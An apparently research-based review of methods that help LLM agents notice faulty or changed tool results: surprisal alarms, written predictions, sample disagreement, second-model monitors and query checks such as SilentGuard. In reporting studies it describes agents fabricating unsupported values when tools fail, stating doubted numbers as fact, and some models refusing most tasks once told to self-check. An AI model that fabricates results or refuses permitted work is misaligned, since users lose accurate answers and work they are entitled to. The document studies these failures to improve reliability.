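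The faults that surprisal missed were also more dangerous. Xu and colleagues calculated the model's most likely next action in cases where no action was already almost certain. The false identifier changed that action in none of 16 cases, and the false status changed it in 6 of 20. Over the rest of the run, the false status changed the most likely action 15 times. Nine of those changes were to actions that alter the database, and none was to a tool that would check the order again. After an error message, 16 of 28 changes were to tools that re-read the data. An alarm based on surprisal would therefore have been most reliable for error messages, which already tended to send the agent back to check.

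If the alarm misses a false value when it arrives, later results may not reveal it. After an error message, the next tool result became harder to predict in all 51 tasks that had one, by a median of 0.085 nats per token, although its text was unchanged. This effect had almost disappeared two calls later. False values did not consistently change how predictable later results were.

These comparisons are easier than running a working alarm, because Xu and colleagues had the true result for each case. A harness would have to flag unusual scores using only the result that arrived, and the study doesn't report a false-alarm rate for doing so. It also covers only one small model and isolated faults. The agent was kept on a prerecorded course, so the study can't show whether it would have recovered.

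### False alarms and missed contradictions

Random identifiers are a common source of noise. An order number with 32 hexadecimal characters, each with a probability of 1/16, adds about 89 nats of surprisal, which would obscure the 6.2 nats from a new field name. Subtracting entropy helps if the model assigns roughly equal probabilities to the possible characters. Leaving out identifiers is safer, but leaving out all numbers would also hide a wrong balance.

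Harmless differences in form can also look surprising. Katz (2026) explains in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* that a model divides its probability among different spellings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "PARIS". If a tool starts writing a balance of 4815 as "4,815.00", the change may therefore set off an alarm even though the amount is the same.

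Text can have high surprisal because its notation is unfamiliar to the model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprisal in nats, for the states of several games. A small Qwen model had a perplexity of 163.9 on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, drawn in symbols. When they added the coordinates of the player, boxes and goals in words, perplexity fell to 19.6, though the puzzle was the same. They caution that perplexity reflects how familiar the text is to the model rather than how unpredictable the environment is.

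Surprisal can also be low when a plan has failed. An agent that calls a tool to check whether it still works may already assign a substantial probability to an error, and after two timeouts a third is easy to predict. The agent still can't carry out the task as planned, even though the model predicted the result.

A wrong value may also seem less surprising if it has already appeared somewhere else. Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, studied this with short Dutch stories. In one, Megan eats a yellow pear but doesn't eat a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The last sentence makes no sense, because she hadn't eaten an apple before. The researchers measured the surprisal of "apple" in four versions of each story:

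| What Megan ate earlier | What she didn't eat | Is "again" coherent? | Surprisal of "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Apple | Yes | Lowest |
| Apple | Pear | Yes | Second lowest |
| Pear | Apple | No | Second highest |
| Pear | Pear | No | Highest |

All ten models followed this order. Surprisal detected the incoherence, but the irrelevant mention of an apple weakened the signal. In similar stories with "too" in place of "again", the six models trained only for Dutch gave about the same surprisal to the two middle versions, so surprisal couldn't separate the coherent story from the incoherent one in those cases. Takmaz and colleagues cite related research that found that models give higher probabilities to words already in the prompt, whether or not those words are relevant.

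Agents' transcripts contain many such distractors. If the wholesaler's stock tool returned product ten's count again for product eleven, the number would be wrong but familiar from earlier in the transcript. The false payment identifiers in the study by Xu and colleagues might also have been harder to catch if they had belonged to another customer mentioned earlier.

### Which model does the scoring

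Many commercial providers don't return probabilities for input tokens, which include tool results, and probabilities for the text the agent writes are no substitute. A tester can have an open-weight model read the same transcript, but this measures that model's expectations, not the agent's. That may be enough to detect a new format, which would surprise most models.

The same restriction applies to the method in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025). They describe it as compatible with models available only through an API, but it needs a probability for every input token. They tested whether these probabilities could predict a model's mistakes before it answered. The models had to judge whether expressions in five datasets were literal or figurative. They trained a classifier on the surprisal, entropy and two related measures of each input sentence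 to predict which answers would be wrong.

Simple averages, such as the mean log-probability, often missed every error by the larger models. The fuller set of measures improved detection on every dataset and for every model family. Measuring the difficult phrase separately from the rest of the sentence also helped for larger models. This supports scoring a tool's fields one by one, but the evidence is indirect. The classifier needed labelled errors for training, and misreading an idiom is quite different from misreading a stock count.

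An agent's training can also make its token probabilities a poor measure of surprise. When developers fine-tune agents on recorded runs, they usually train them to predict only the agent's own text. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) compared this method with one that also trains the model to predict terminal output. Both methods used the same 50,000 recordings, in which terminal output made up about 45% of the tokens. After the usual training, the model predicted most terminal output worse than it had before any fine-tuning. With the added training, it predicted the output better, including error lines. The largest gain was on a fixed header that begins every result, but predictions of other text improved as well.

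High surprisal from an ordinary fine-tuned agent may therefore partly reflect knowledge of terminals lost during fine-tuning. If the original model is available, it may be better for measuring surprise. Training agents to predict output might also make real anomalies stand out more by lowering the surprisal of ordinary results, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

They measured task success instead. The two methods gave similar results at first, but differed after reinforcement learning. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 7.2% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks on the first attempt with the added training and 5.6% without it. With the added training, the 8-billion-parameter model solved fewer tasks on the first attempt (11.0% compared with 12.3%) but more within 16 attempts (27.0% compared with 23.6%). These gains could come from trying a wider range of commands, so they aren't evidence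 that the agents noticed more contradictions.

### An experiment that would settle it

No published study appears to have tested surprisal as an alarm for lasting changes in an agent's tools. Such a test would need an open-weight agent and several kinds of run:

| Run | In the stock example | What a good alarm would do |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The tool counts bottles throughout | Stay silent |
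| Harmless novelty | A new field gives the warehouse's address | Stay silent |
| Passing fault | One count is wrong | Flag that result only |
| Lasting change with a clue | Counts are in cases, with a unit field | Sound at product eleven or soon after |
| Lasting change without a clue | Counts are in cases, with no unit field | Sound after several unusually low counts |

Existing benchmarks could supply the tasks. Toh and colleagues' benchmark already includes both lasting changes and timeouts. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for more realistic tasks. The system finds an assumption behind a successful run, changes the environment to break that assumption, and checks that the task is still solvable. The chest game is much simpler, but it lets the tester calculate the correct belief after every failure and compare it with the model's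 surprisal.

For each type of change, the tester would report the AUROC, the number of false alarms per 100 ordinary calls and the number of calls before the alarm sounded. The tester should score raw surprisal, excess surprisal and the running sum separately, both with the current transcript and with one saved before the change, and compare them with a short script that looks for error messages and new field names. The script would catch the change from "balance" to "amount" with very little computation, so surprisal is worth using only if it finds contradictions that the script misses.

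The tester should record whether the agent registers the change separately from its surprisal. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) does this in a simpler setting. It secretly replaces every "the" in a model's answer with another word, such as "scarf", while the model is writing. It then measures the surprisal of the text that follows and has a language model judge from the reply whether the model writing it noticed. The two measurements can give different results. G. and Lindsey found that when Llama reported that someone else had written the start of its answer, it didn't rely on its internal signal of surprise.

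Finally, the harness could pass the alarm to the agent as a short note that the last result looks unusual. One group of runs would get the note when the alarm sounds, another would get it equally often but at random times, and a third would get no note. If the first two groups improved equally, the benefit would come from the reminder to check, not from surprisal.

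## Having the agent state what it expects before it acts

A written prediction works with any model because, unlike surprisal, it doesn't require access to token probabilities. The agent writes what it expects an action to produce, the harness carries out the action, and a model or program compares the result with the prediction. If the two agree, the agent continues with its plan; otherwise, it makes a new plan based on the result.

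*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) shows what can happen when an agent doesn't compare the result it expected with the one it got. Agents in a text maze planned several moves at once and named the room that each move would reach. In 809 of 3,953 planning rounds (20%), a move led to a different room from the one in the plan, and the agent carried on. In all but four of those rounds, the game exposed the mistake by rejecting a later action in the same plan, whereas the wholesaler's ordering system would accept an order for 460 bottles.

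### Choices in the procedure

The agent's prediction has to be specific enough to be wrong. Suppose the stock tool's first ten results were between 150 and 420 bottles, and it then returns 40 for the eleventh product.

| Prediction | Does the result match? | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "The tool will return the current stock" | Yes | Almost any result would match |
| "Between 100 and 450 bottles" | No | Misses a change that leaves the number in this range |
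| "310 bottles" | No | Most correct results would fail too |
| "After my order, stock plus bottles on order will be 500" | Yes, 40 + 460 | Rests on the same mistaken unit |

The last prediction is precise, but it can't expose the error because the agent derived it from the false assumption. Asking the agent to fill in several separate fields can discourage vague predictions. *EvoBelief* (2026) prompts the agent for the expected outcome, the observable change, whether the action is feasible, and any critical unknown.

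The agent can compare its prediction with the result itself, but it may explain away a mismatch. In *EvoBelief*, the model reports whether its prediction matched, and a program decides whether that report counts as evidence for a learned rule. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) uses a separate model call for the comparison, which is given only the earlier observation, action, prediction and result from a single step.

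If the comparison produces a score, someone has to set a threshold. *WebATLAS* (2025), a web agent, replans when

‖o_observed − o_expected‖ > ε

where the left side is the distance between the actual and expected observations. A small ε makes the agent replan over trivial differences, and a large one lets real contradictions pass. The agent's confidence matters too, since a failed guess is weaker evidence than a failed firm prediction. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) applies a threshold to confidence for a different purpose, and shows the agent a prediction only if the model that made it was confident enough.

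Some actions, such as opening an unfamiliar drawer, have results that the agent can't predict in detail. Exempting these actions from the prediction step avoids many false alarms, but it also removes the check where the agent is most likely to learn something new.

### Checking a batch of planned actions

*As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Harbin Institute of Technology, used written expectations to make agents cheaper to run. A ReAct agent calls the model before every action. Planning several actions in one call is cheaper, but the agent then chooses the later actions without seeing the results of the earlier ones.

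Their method, expectation-observation verification, has the model plan up to five actions and write a short expected result for each. The harness executes them one at a time. For text, it converts the expectation and the result into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning, and calculates their cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u and v are the two embeddings, and identical sentences score 1. If the score is above 0.6, the harness continues with the batch. Otherwise it discards the remaining actions and prompts the model for a new plan. For images, a vision-language model judges whether the image fits the expectation.

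In one example from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, the agent is trying to heat a glass cup but hasn't noticed that the oven is closed.

| Planned action | Expected result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Move the cup to the oven | "You move the glass cup to the oven." | The move failed, and the reply gave the closed oven as the reason |
| Close the oven | "The oven is now closed." | Discarded |
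| Turn on the oven | "The oven is now activated." | Discarded |
| Wait | "You decide to wait for 10 iterations." | Discarded |

The agent then opened the oven and tried again. An agent with a similar plan but no check turned on the empty oven, waited and inspected it.

Zhu and colleagues compared three ways of running agents on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and EB-Habitat, a household simulation with images. Scores range from 0 to 100. Token use is weighted by price and given relative to the step-by-step agent's.

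| Benchmark | Step by step | Batches without checks | Batches with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 88.8 | 83.6 (57% of tokens) | 88.6 (65%) |
| ScienceWorld | 89.4 | 82.6 (41%) | 88.9 (69%) |
| EB-Habitat | 66.9 | 56.6 (38%) | 67.8 (71%) |

Adding the checks recovered nearly all the performance lost by batching, and the agent still used 29–35% fewer weighted tokens than the step-by-step agent. Across 28 pairs of runs, some with additional planning methods, the checked batches scored on average 0.05 points higher than step-by-step execution (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.43), and no pair differed by more than two points. These results show no sign of a large difference, though many pairs share models and tasks and so aren't fully independent.

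The gain is therefore in cost. The written expectations didn't make the checked agent more successful than the step-by-step agent, which already has every result available before it acts. They may have helped the checked agent notice some contradictions, but these scores aren't evidence that they did.

### How much the expectations contributed

Zhu and colleagues also tested a simpler harness that replanned only when the environment reported a failed action. Their method scored 3.73 points higher than this harness on ALFWorld and 5.21 points higher on ScienceWorld, but they ran each comparison with only one model. The ALFWorld difference amounts to five of 134 tasks and could be due to chance.

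The difference might also come from how the method treats information-seeking actions, such as looking around. The harness doesn't check their results, but it discards any actions of other kinds planned after them, so the model has to read the new information before it takes such an action. In another test with DeepSeek-V3.2 on ALFWorld, the agent wrote no expectations, and each batch ended after its first action that wasn't information-seeking. It scored 94.78, the same as the full method and the step-by-step agent. It used 32% more tokens than the full method, so here too the expectations reduced token use without raising the score.

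Under this exemption, the harness skipped the check for 64% of actions in the text environments and 59% in EB-Habitat. In the wholesaler's case, calling the stock tool is an information-seeking action, so the harness wouldn't compare the 40 with anything. It would only make the agent read the result before ordering, which a step-by-step agent does anyway. For such calls, it might be better to have the agent predict the form of the result, including its unit and plausible range, even if it can't predict the value.

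The comparison worked almost perfectly on text. Two people labelled 300 pairs of expectations and results from each benchmark. The embeddings found every mismatch in both text environments, with a precision of 100% on ALFWorld and 96.46% on ScienceWorld. But these environments return set phrases, many of which appear as examples in the agent's instructions, so the agent can often predict a successful result word for word. Ordinary tools return more varied text. Embeddings can also give nearly the same score to sentences that differ in one number, so "the tool returns 480 bottles" and "the tool returns 40 bottles" would probably pass a threshold of 0.6. For numerical results, a program that compares the numbers directly would be more reliable.

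On images, precision was 89.38% and recall 87.07%, but these figures make the checker look better than it was. Of the 300 cases, it was right in 202 of the 232 where the action had failed and left the scene unchanged, but in only 44 of the 68 where the action had succeeded. The published precision and recall match these counts exactly if the failed actions were the only mismatches, which would mean the checker raised a false alarm in 24 of the 68 matching cases, or 35%. At the same error rates, if only 10% of results were mismatches, about one alarm in five would be correct.

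Judging by those counts, the image sample also seems to have contained no action that succeeded but had an unexpected effect. Such an action would be the closest equivalent to a quiet failure. The oven failure wasn't quiet, because the result explains what went wrong. The environments' rules also stayed the same throughout each task, so the study doesn't test how the method responds to a changed tool.

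### Predictions written as code

A program can make a stricter comparison than an embedding. AdaPlanner, a 2023 method that Zhu and colleagues adapted to newer models, has the model write its whole plan as Python code with assertions, conditions that must hold for the program to continue. After the agent heats some bread, for example, the program checks that the environment's reply contains the expected sentence. If an assertion fails, the model receives the error, the current state and a record of what happened, then revises the code and resumes from a suitable step.

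An assertion that the stock is between 100 and 450 would have stopped the wholesaler's agent at product eleven. But an assertion that requires exact wording also fails when a tool merely rephrases its reply. In the ALFWorld comparison, AdaPlanner scored lower and used more tokens than expectation-observation verification.

In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program that predicts the next observation after any action. Their harness runs this program before each step of a plan and discards the rest of the plan at the first wrong prediction. On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with this harness and 58.7% in Claude Code, its ordinary coding harness. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with first-time human players.

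Zeng and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to see which mattered. They ran these tests with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that took people the most actions.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full harness | 72.9% |
| Revised programs not checked against past results | 62.3% |
| No automated planning | 59.2% |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Plans continue after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

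Stopping automatically after a wrong prediction made the largest difference. In one game, the agent assumed that it could use refuelling stations repeatedly, though each worked only once. Without the automatic stop, it carried on for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of the actions taken without the automatic stop came after a wrong prediction within the same plan.

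This supports checking predictions more strongly than the household tasks do, because the agent has to discover the rules and its early ideas are often wrong. But the comparison is still between plans that stop and plans that don't. An agent that considered every result before its next action might also have noticed the empty station.

Checking revisions against past results helps keep the agent from overreacting to a surprise. Without this check, one revision improved the program's predictions for the current level but reduced its agreement with the game's whole history from 97.7% to 65.2%. After a lasting change, a program would have to fit the results from both before and after the change to pass the same check. The wholesaler's agent would need a rule that treats the first ten counts as bottles and later ones as cases. Zeng and colleagues describe each environment as having fixed, hidden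 rules, so their results don't show whether agents would find such a rule.

### Writing and revising beliefs

Wang and colleagues, who introduced the term belief inertia, proposed a remedy called Estimate-Verify-Update. At each step, the agent writes what it expected from its last action, compares this with the result, and writes a revised summary of the state of the world. It then uses that summary to choose its next action.

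Despite the name, the estimate isn't a true prediction. Wang and colleagues define it as

E_t ~ π(· | B_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

which means that the model π writes the estimate E_t after receiving the previous belief B_{t−1}, the last action a_{t−1} and the new observation o_t. Their prompt likewise asks the agent what it expected to see once the result is already in front of it. The agent can therefore adjust its stated expectation to fit the result, as people do in hindsight. Asking for the estimate before the harness executes the action would prevent this.

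Wang and colleagues tested the method on familiar and unfamiliar tasks in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and VirtualHome, another household simulation. Adding it to a ReAct prompt for DeepSeek V3.2 raised the success rate by 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points, or 1.9 on average. The smallest gain was a single task out of 140. Gains were much larger, averaging 10.4 points, when they trained small models to use the method. On unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, the success rate of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on recorded runs rose from 13.7% to 45.3%.

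The researchers used several controls to test other explanations for the gains. To check whether the agent had missed the contradictory result because the transcript was long, they cut the history to the last two turns in the cases of neglect they had collected. The agent still ignored the result in 95% of them. They also tried adding other kinds of text, such as a belief summary with no expectation, a repetition of the observation, or a prediction of what a possible action would do. Estimate-Verify-Update did better than all of these, which suggests that comparing an expectation with the result helps more than writing down a belief alone.

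In the most relevant control, the agent was told to reflect several times instead of using Estimate-Verify-Update. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded in 46.3% of tasks with this control, using an average of 153 reasoning tokens, and in 49.8% with Estimate-Verify-Update, using 138. The gain therefore doesn't seem to come from more text alone. But if this test used the 134 unfamiliar tasks, as the matching score in the main results suggests, the gap is only about five tasks. The test also compares two whole prompts, and the reflecting agent wasn't told to write a belief summary, so the difference can't be attributed to the expectation alone.

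Wang and colleagues also measured the agent's belief after each stage and found that it moved towards the truth, with the largest shift after the update. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because after the update the agent has just written down the belief that the yes-or-no question tests.

The summary replaces much of the earlier history, which reduced average token use per task from 1,213 to 893 in one comparison. But it can also omit details the agent needs later, because the prompt tells the agent to leave out irrelevant objects. If the wholesaler's agent decided that "unit: case" was irrelevant, the field would be missing from the summary when the agent reached product twelve. A harness could reduce this risk by keeping the original results in a file that the agent can search.

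### Training agents to predict

An agent can compare results only with the predictions it is able to make, and small models predict unfamiliar environments badly. Chen and colleagues trained models to predict what would happen in unfamiliar games before training them to win. The model first played by itself, writing the current state, a plan and the state it expected after its moves. The researchers replaced its descriptions of both states with the true ones, fine-tuned the model on the corrected recordings, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it to win.

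Adding coordinates to the puzzle description and training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in prediction raised its success on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from 25.6% with reinforcement learning alone to 59.8%. Most of that gain came from the coordinates, which raised success to 52.7% by themselves. On FrozenLake, where the player crosses slippery ice, coordinates raised success only from 22.1% to 27.6%, and the training in prediction raised it to 70.9%.

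To separate the prediction from the planning text around it, Chen and colleagues compared three versions on Sokoban without coordinates.

| What the agent wrote before acting | Success on one attempt | Success within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 25.6% | 34.0% |
| Prediction only | 28.9% | 37.3% |
| Plan and prediction | 36.3% | 40.6% |

The prediction seems to add something the plan doesn't. However, the plan-only scores come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without the fine-tuning on true states, so the agents being compared differ in their training as well as in what they write. In another test, hiding the true states during fine-tuning removed the benefit, so extra training alone probably doesn't explain it. All the figures come from single runs.

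These agents learned to make better predictions, but the harness didn't flag the ones that failed. Their predictions also remained unreliable. On Sokoban, accuracy rose from 31.9% to 46.6% during reinforcement learning, so a harness that replanned after every wrong prediction would still have interrupted the agent more than half the time. Training on Sokoban also didn't help with a different game, FrozenLake, where the trained model solved 15.9% of puzzles and the untrained model solved 17.2%.

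Better predictions can also prevent failures. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to predict how environments respond. In one task, the model had to fix a mail server that was rejecting messages. It correctly predicted that changing the routing alone wouldn't work, because the server checks recipients before routing, so it changed the recipient settings instead. The same model without this training predicted the wrong order and ran out of time.

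### After a rule has changed

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) tested agents after an unannounced rule change but did not have them write down predictions. The agent places objects on a machine to find out which ones make it light up. At first, the machine lights up only when two particular objects are on it together. After a set number of successes, the rule changes and a different object works alone.

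The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 either a plain prompt, a procedure with four stages (explore, combine, evaluate, verify), or the same procedure with a monitor. The monitor was a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which read the last five messages and a summary of the exploration. It gave a score from 0 to 10 for whether a rule that had worked several times had stopped working. If the score was 6 or higher, the harness told the agent that it could now investigate a possible rule change. Each version had 110 runs in which the rule changed after the third success.

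| Version | Correct answers | No success after the change | Correct if the machine lit up again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 87.3% | 10.9% | 97.5% |
| Four stages | 77.3% | 21.8% | 98.7% |
| Four stages and monitor | 89.1% | 9.1% | 97.9% |

The monitor helped the agent with the four-stage procedure, but the result beat the plain prompt by only two runs. Alderete and colleagues attribute the failures in the middle column to agents that answered before seeing any evidence of the change. But they sorted the runs by how many times the machine lit up, so an agent that saw the old combination fail and then gave up would also be in the middle column. The high percentages in the last column may therefore leave out some agents that failed to adapt.

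When the new rule was harder and required three objects together, the version with the monitor was correct in every run where the machine lit up again, compared with 80% for the plain prompt. In a larger follow-up, the researchers attribute 94% of the gain in accuracy to the four stages and the remaining 6% to the monitor. Noticing that the old rule had failed seems to have been easier than working out the new one. The monitor gave no reliable benefit when the machine worked only 70% of the time, so that the agent had to distinguish random failures from a wrong rule.

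A benchmark with mapping drift, such as the one by Toh and colleagues, would test written predictions on a kind of change that the household tasks lack. One group of agents would predict the unit, range and format of each result before the tool call, and a program would report any mismatch to them. A second group would write the same kind of predictions but get no mismatch reports, and a third would write a note of equal length about its plan. If the second group noticed more changes than the third, writing the prediction would help by itself. Any further advantage for the first group would come from the mismatch reports. Runs without a change would show how often each group suspected a tool that was working normally.

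## Comparing samples and adding outside checks

An agent's prediction can rest on the same mistaken assumption as its plan, in which case comparing the prediction with the result won't reveal the mistake. A harness can look for such mistakes by sampling the model several times and treating disagreement among the samples as a warning, or by testing the result against something outside the agent, such as another query, a written rule or a second model.

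### Disagreement as a warning

Suppose the harness pauses after the stock tool returns 40 and samples the agent's next action five times without executing any of them. Four samples order 460 bottles and one orders 20. The disagreement doesn't show which order is right, but the harness can use it to flag the unit for someone to check.

Now suppose each sample misses the changed unit with probability 0.7. If the samples are independent, the probability that at least three of the five miss it is

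Σ C(5, m) × 0.7^m × 0.3^(5−m) ≈ 0.84, summed over m = 3, 4, 5

so a majority vote does worse than a single sample. But the probability that at least one sample notices the change is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 0.83. The five samples are no use for voting and quite good as an alarm.

That depends on the samples being independent, and samples that read the same transcript rarely are. In every row below, a single sample misses the change 70% of the time.

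| How the misses are distributed | Majority misses the change | Samples disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 84% | 83% |
| All miss in 60% of tasks; in the rest, each misses with probability 0.25 | 64% | 30% |
| All miss together or all notice together | 70% | 0% |

If the harness had cut "unit: case" from the result, none of the five samples would have had that information, and all five would probably have ordered 460. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar problem with a monitor that repeatedly reads a model's answer during one line of reasoning. The readings share most of their history, so an error in that history makes them all wrong.

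### What sampling has achieved in agents

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting over sampled reasoning in 2022 and called it self-consistency. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting over 40 samples raised PaLM-540B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting can work even when most samples are wrong, as long as the wrong answers differ from each other. After a rule change, many samples may give the same wrong answer out of habit. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that when samples share a wrong answer, extra samples only reinforce it, and that neither agreement nor token entropy in a few samples showed which problems voting would harm.

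In agents, disagreement between runs has been more useful for deciding whether to answer than for choosing an answer by vote. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that require searching several documents. A vote among three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87–88% for three of the models, but barely helped Gemini 3 Pro.

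The filter also withheld many correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 81.5% of the time in a single run and 87.8% of the time when three runs agreed, which happened on 61.8% of the questions. These figures mean that the filter stopped about 59% of the wrong answers and 33% of the correct ones. Across the four models, measures of disagreement predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78, though Mehta reports only the best measure for each model, which may overstate how well disagreement predicts errors. Disagreement predicted errors better than the models' stated confidence, which was close to guessing.

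An earlier method, *UProp* (2025), samples whole runs as well as single steps. On operating-system tasks, it improved AUROC by 2.3–9.2% over older uncertainty measures. These tests show whether disagreement between samples predicts wrong answers in general, but they don't show whether it reveals a missed contradiction, because none of them changed a tool during a run.

The harness also needs a rule for which differences count. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared repeated runs on 19 tool-calling tasks. When the runs used similar sequences of tools, 90.2% were correct, compared with 61.2% when the sequences varied. Differences in the arguments had no clear link with errors. But in the wholesaler's case, a good order and a bad one differ only in an argument, 20 or 460. Counting every difference can also lower success. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026),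 raising the number of votes per action from one to 20 lowered success on one benchmark from 22.6% to 15.1%, probably because equivalent actions with different wording split the vote.

Reasoning may make dissent rarer among the errors that remain. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same two Qwen3 models and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincided. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, that probability is

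Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Five wrong orders, four of them for 460 bottles and one for 480, would score 12/20, or 0.6. Reasoning raised the score in all ten comparisons, typically by 0.13. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning, so voting didn't become less useful overall. A user still benefits from the better accuracy, but has less reason to trust agreement on a hard problem.

Using models from different developers should make shared mistakes less likely, but *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites evidence that confident errors recur across providers. Disagreement between samples shows only that the model is uncertain. Xu and colleagues point out that it doesn't identify which tool fault caused the disagreement or what the agent should do next.

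### A second model that monitors the first

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested an outside check in a sandbox with real files, databases and a local web server. They injected nine kinds of fault into 30 tasks and compared each final answer with the truth.

| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
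| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

"Fabricated" covers any wrong or unsupported value that the agent states as fact, including the result of correct arithmetic on incomplete data. For example, one agent received half the rows of a table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total. The true total was $48,750.

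Partial data caused the most fabrication, in 38.3% of runs, even though the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. When the system denied access to a file, agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs and admitted failure in 78.1%. To check that the returned content mattered rather than the type of fault, Kaynar and colleagues varied only that content. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data and in 16.0% of runs with an explicit denial.

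The researchers then added a monitor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. Once an error appeared, the monitor reviewed each step and could send the agent advice. Before the agent submitted an answer, a program checked whether the answer's main values appeared in any tool output and recalculated simple totals. The model judged only whether the answer addressed the question. If a check failed, the agent could revise its answer once.

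With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. A stronger model also gave advice on how to recover, and the study doesn't test the final checks without that advice, so some of the gain may come from it. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less often but gave fewer correct answers.

An earlier version only asked the monitoring model whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones. A confident closing message can also mislead judges that read only a transcript, which is another reason to have a program compare values wherever possible.

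The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of 324 such runs it never acted, because no error appeared that would activate it. The final check couldn't help much either, because a total calculated from half the rows agrees with the rows the agent received. The wholesaler's 40 would also pass, since it is in the tool's output.

### Evidence, permission and enforcement

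A check can expose a wrong value that looks fine by itself if it asks the tool further questions. Dip and colleagues built this into a harness called SilentGuard. Suppose the wholesaler's agent asks a catalogue how many red wines come from France. There are 150 red wines, 60 of them French, but the catalogue ignores the country filter and returns 150. The harness then asks for the number of red wines that aren't French and for the number of all red wines. If C is the last condition and G stands for the others, a working catalogue must satisfy

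N(G and C) + N(G and not C) = N(G)

With working filters, 60 + 90 = 150. The faulty catalogue ignores the country both times, so the harness gets 150 + 150 on the left and 150 on the right. This mismatch is evidence of a fault, and detecting it doesn't require the correct answer.

The researchers tested seven open-weight models on tasks of this kind, with faults that recurred on every call. They varied whether anyone had evidence of the fault, whether the agent was allowed to answer "cannot be determined", and whether the harness blocked suspect values.

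| Method | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers with a fault | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74.0% | 16.4% | 84.9% |
| Permission, no evidence | 73.3% | 16.4% | 86.1% |
| Warning based on evidence | 70.1% | 14.1% | 86.3% |
| Warning and permission | 18.2% | 5.0% | 83.5% |
| Judge without evidence, blocking | 70.8% | 16.7% | 83.7% |
| Judge with evidence, blocking | 6.1% | 3.5% | 81.7% |
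| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 2.4% | 84.9% |

A judge model that saw the results of the extra queries flagged 82.4% of runs with a fault and 13.9% of runs without one. But when its verdict was only advice, the agents still reported the flagged number in 77.4% of the flagged runs. The agents did notice such advice. In a related test, where the harness itself issued the warning, their stated confidence fell sharply and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning.

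After a warning, permission to decline cut wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%. The tasks had told agents to return a count, so some may have reported a number they doubted because the instructions seemed to require one. The added prompt also said that APIs can return wrong data, so permission wasn't the only difference. But the same prompt without evidence changed almost nothing, much as Kraishan found for an instruction to check every result. Permission also didn't work equally well for all seven models, whose wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59%.

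SilentGuard takes the decision away from the agent. If a result fails the identity twice, the harness removes the number and accepts only a count that has passed. This worked on newer models too. GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers in 89.4% of runs with no guard, 11.3% with a warning, 2.3% with both a warning and permission, and none with SilentGuard. GPT-5.6 Luna still gave wrong answers in 45.1% of runs with both a warning and permission, but in 1.4% with SilentGuard. Telling the three GPT-5.6 models to run the check themselves also nearly eliminated wrong answers, but their accuracy when there was no fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they refused most of the time.

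SilentGuard keeps its error rate low by declining to answer, not by finding the right number. Dip and colleagues estimate that if a quarter of runs had a fault, SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. An unguarded agent would answer 90% and get 24.6% wrong.

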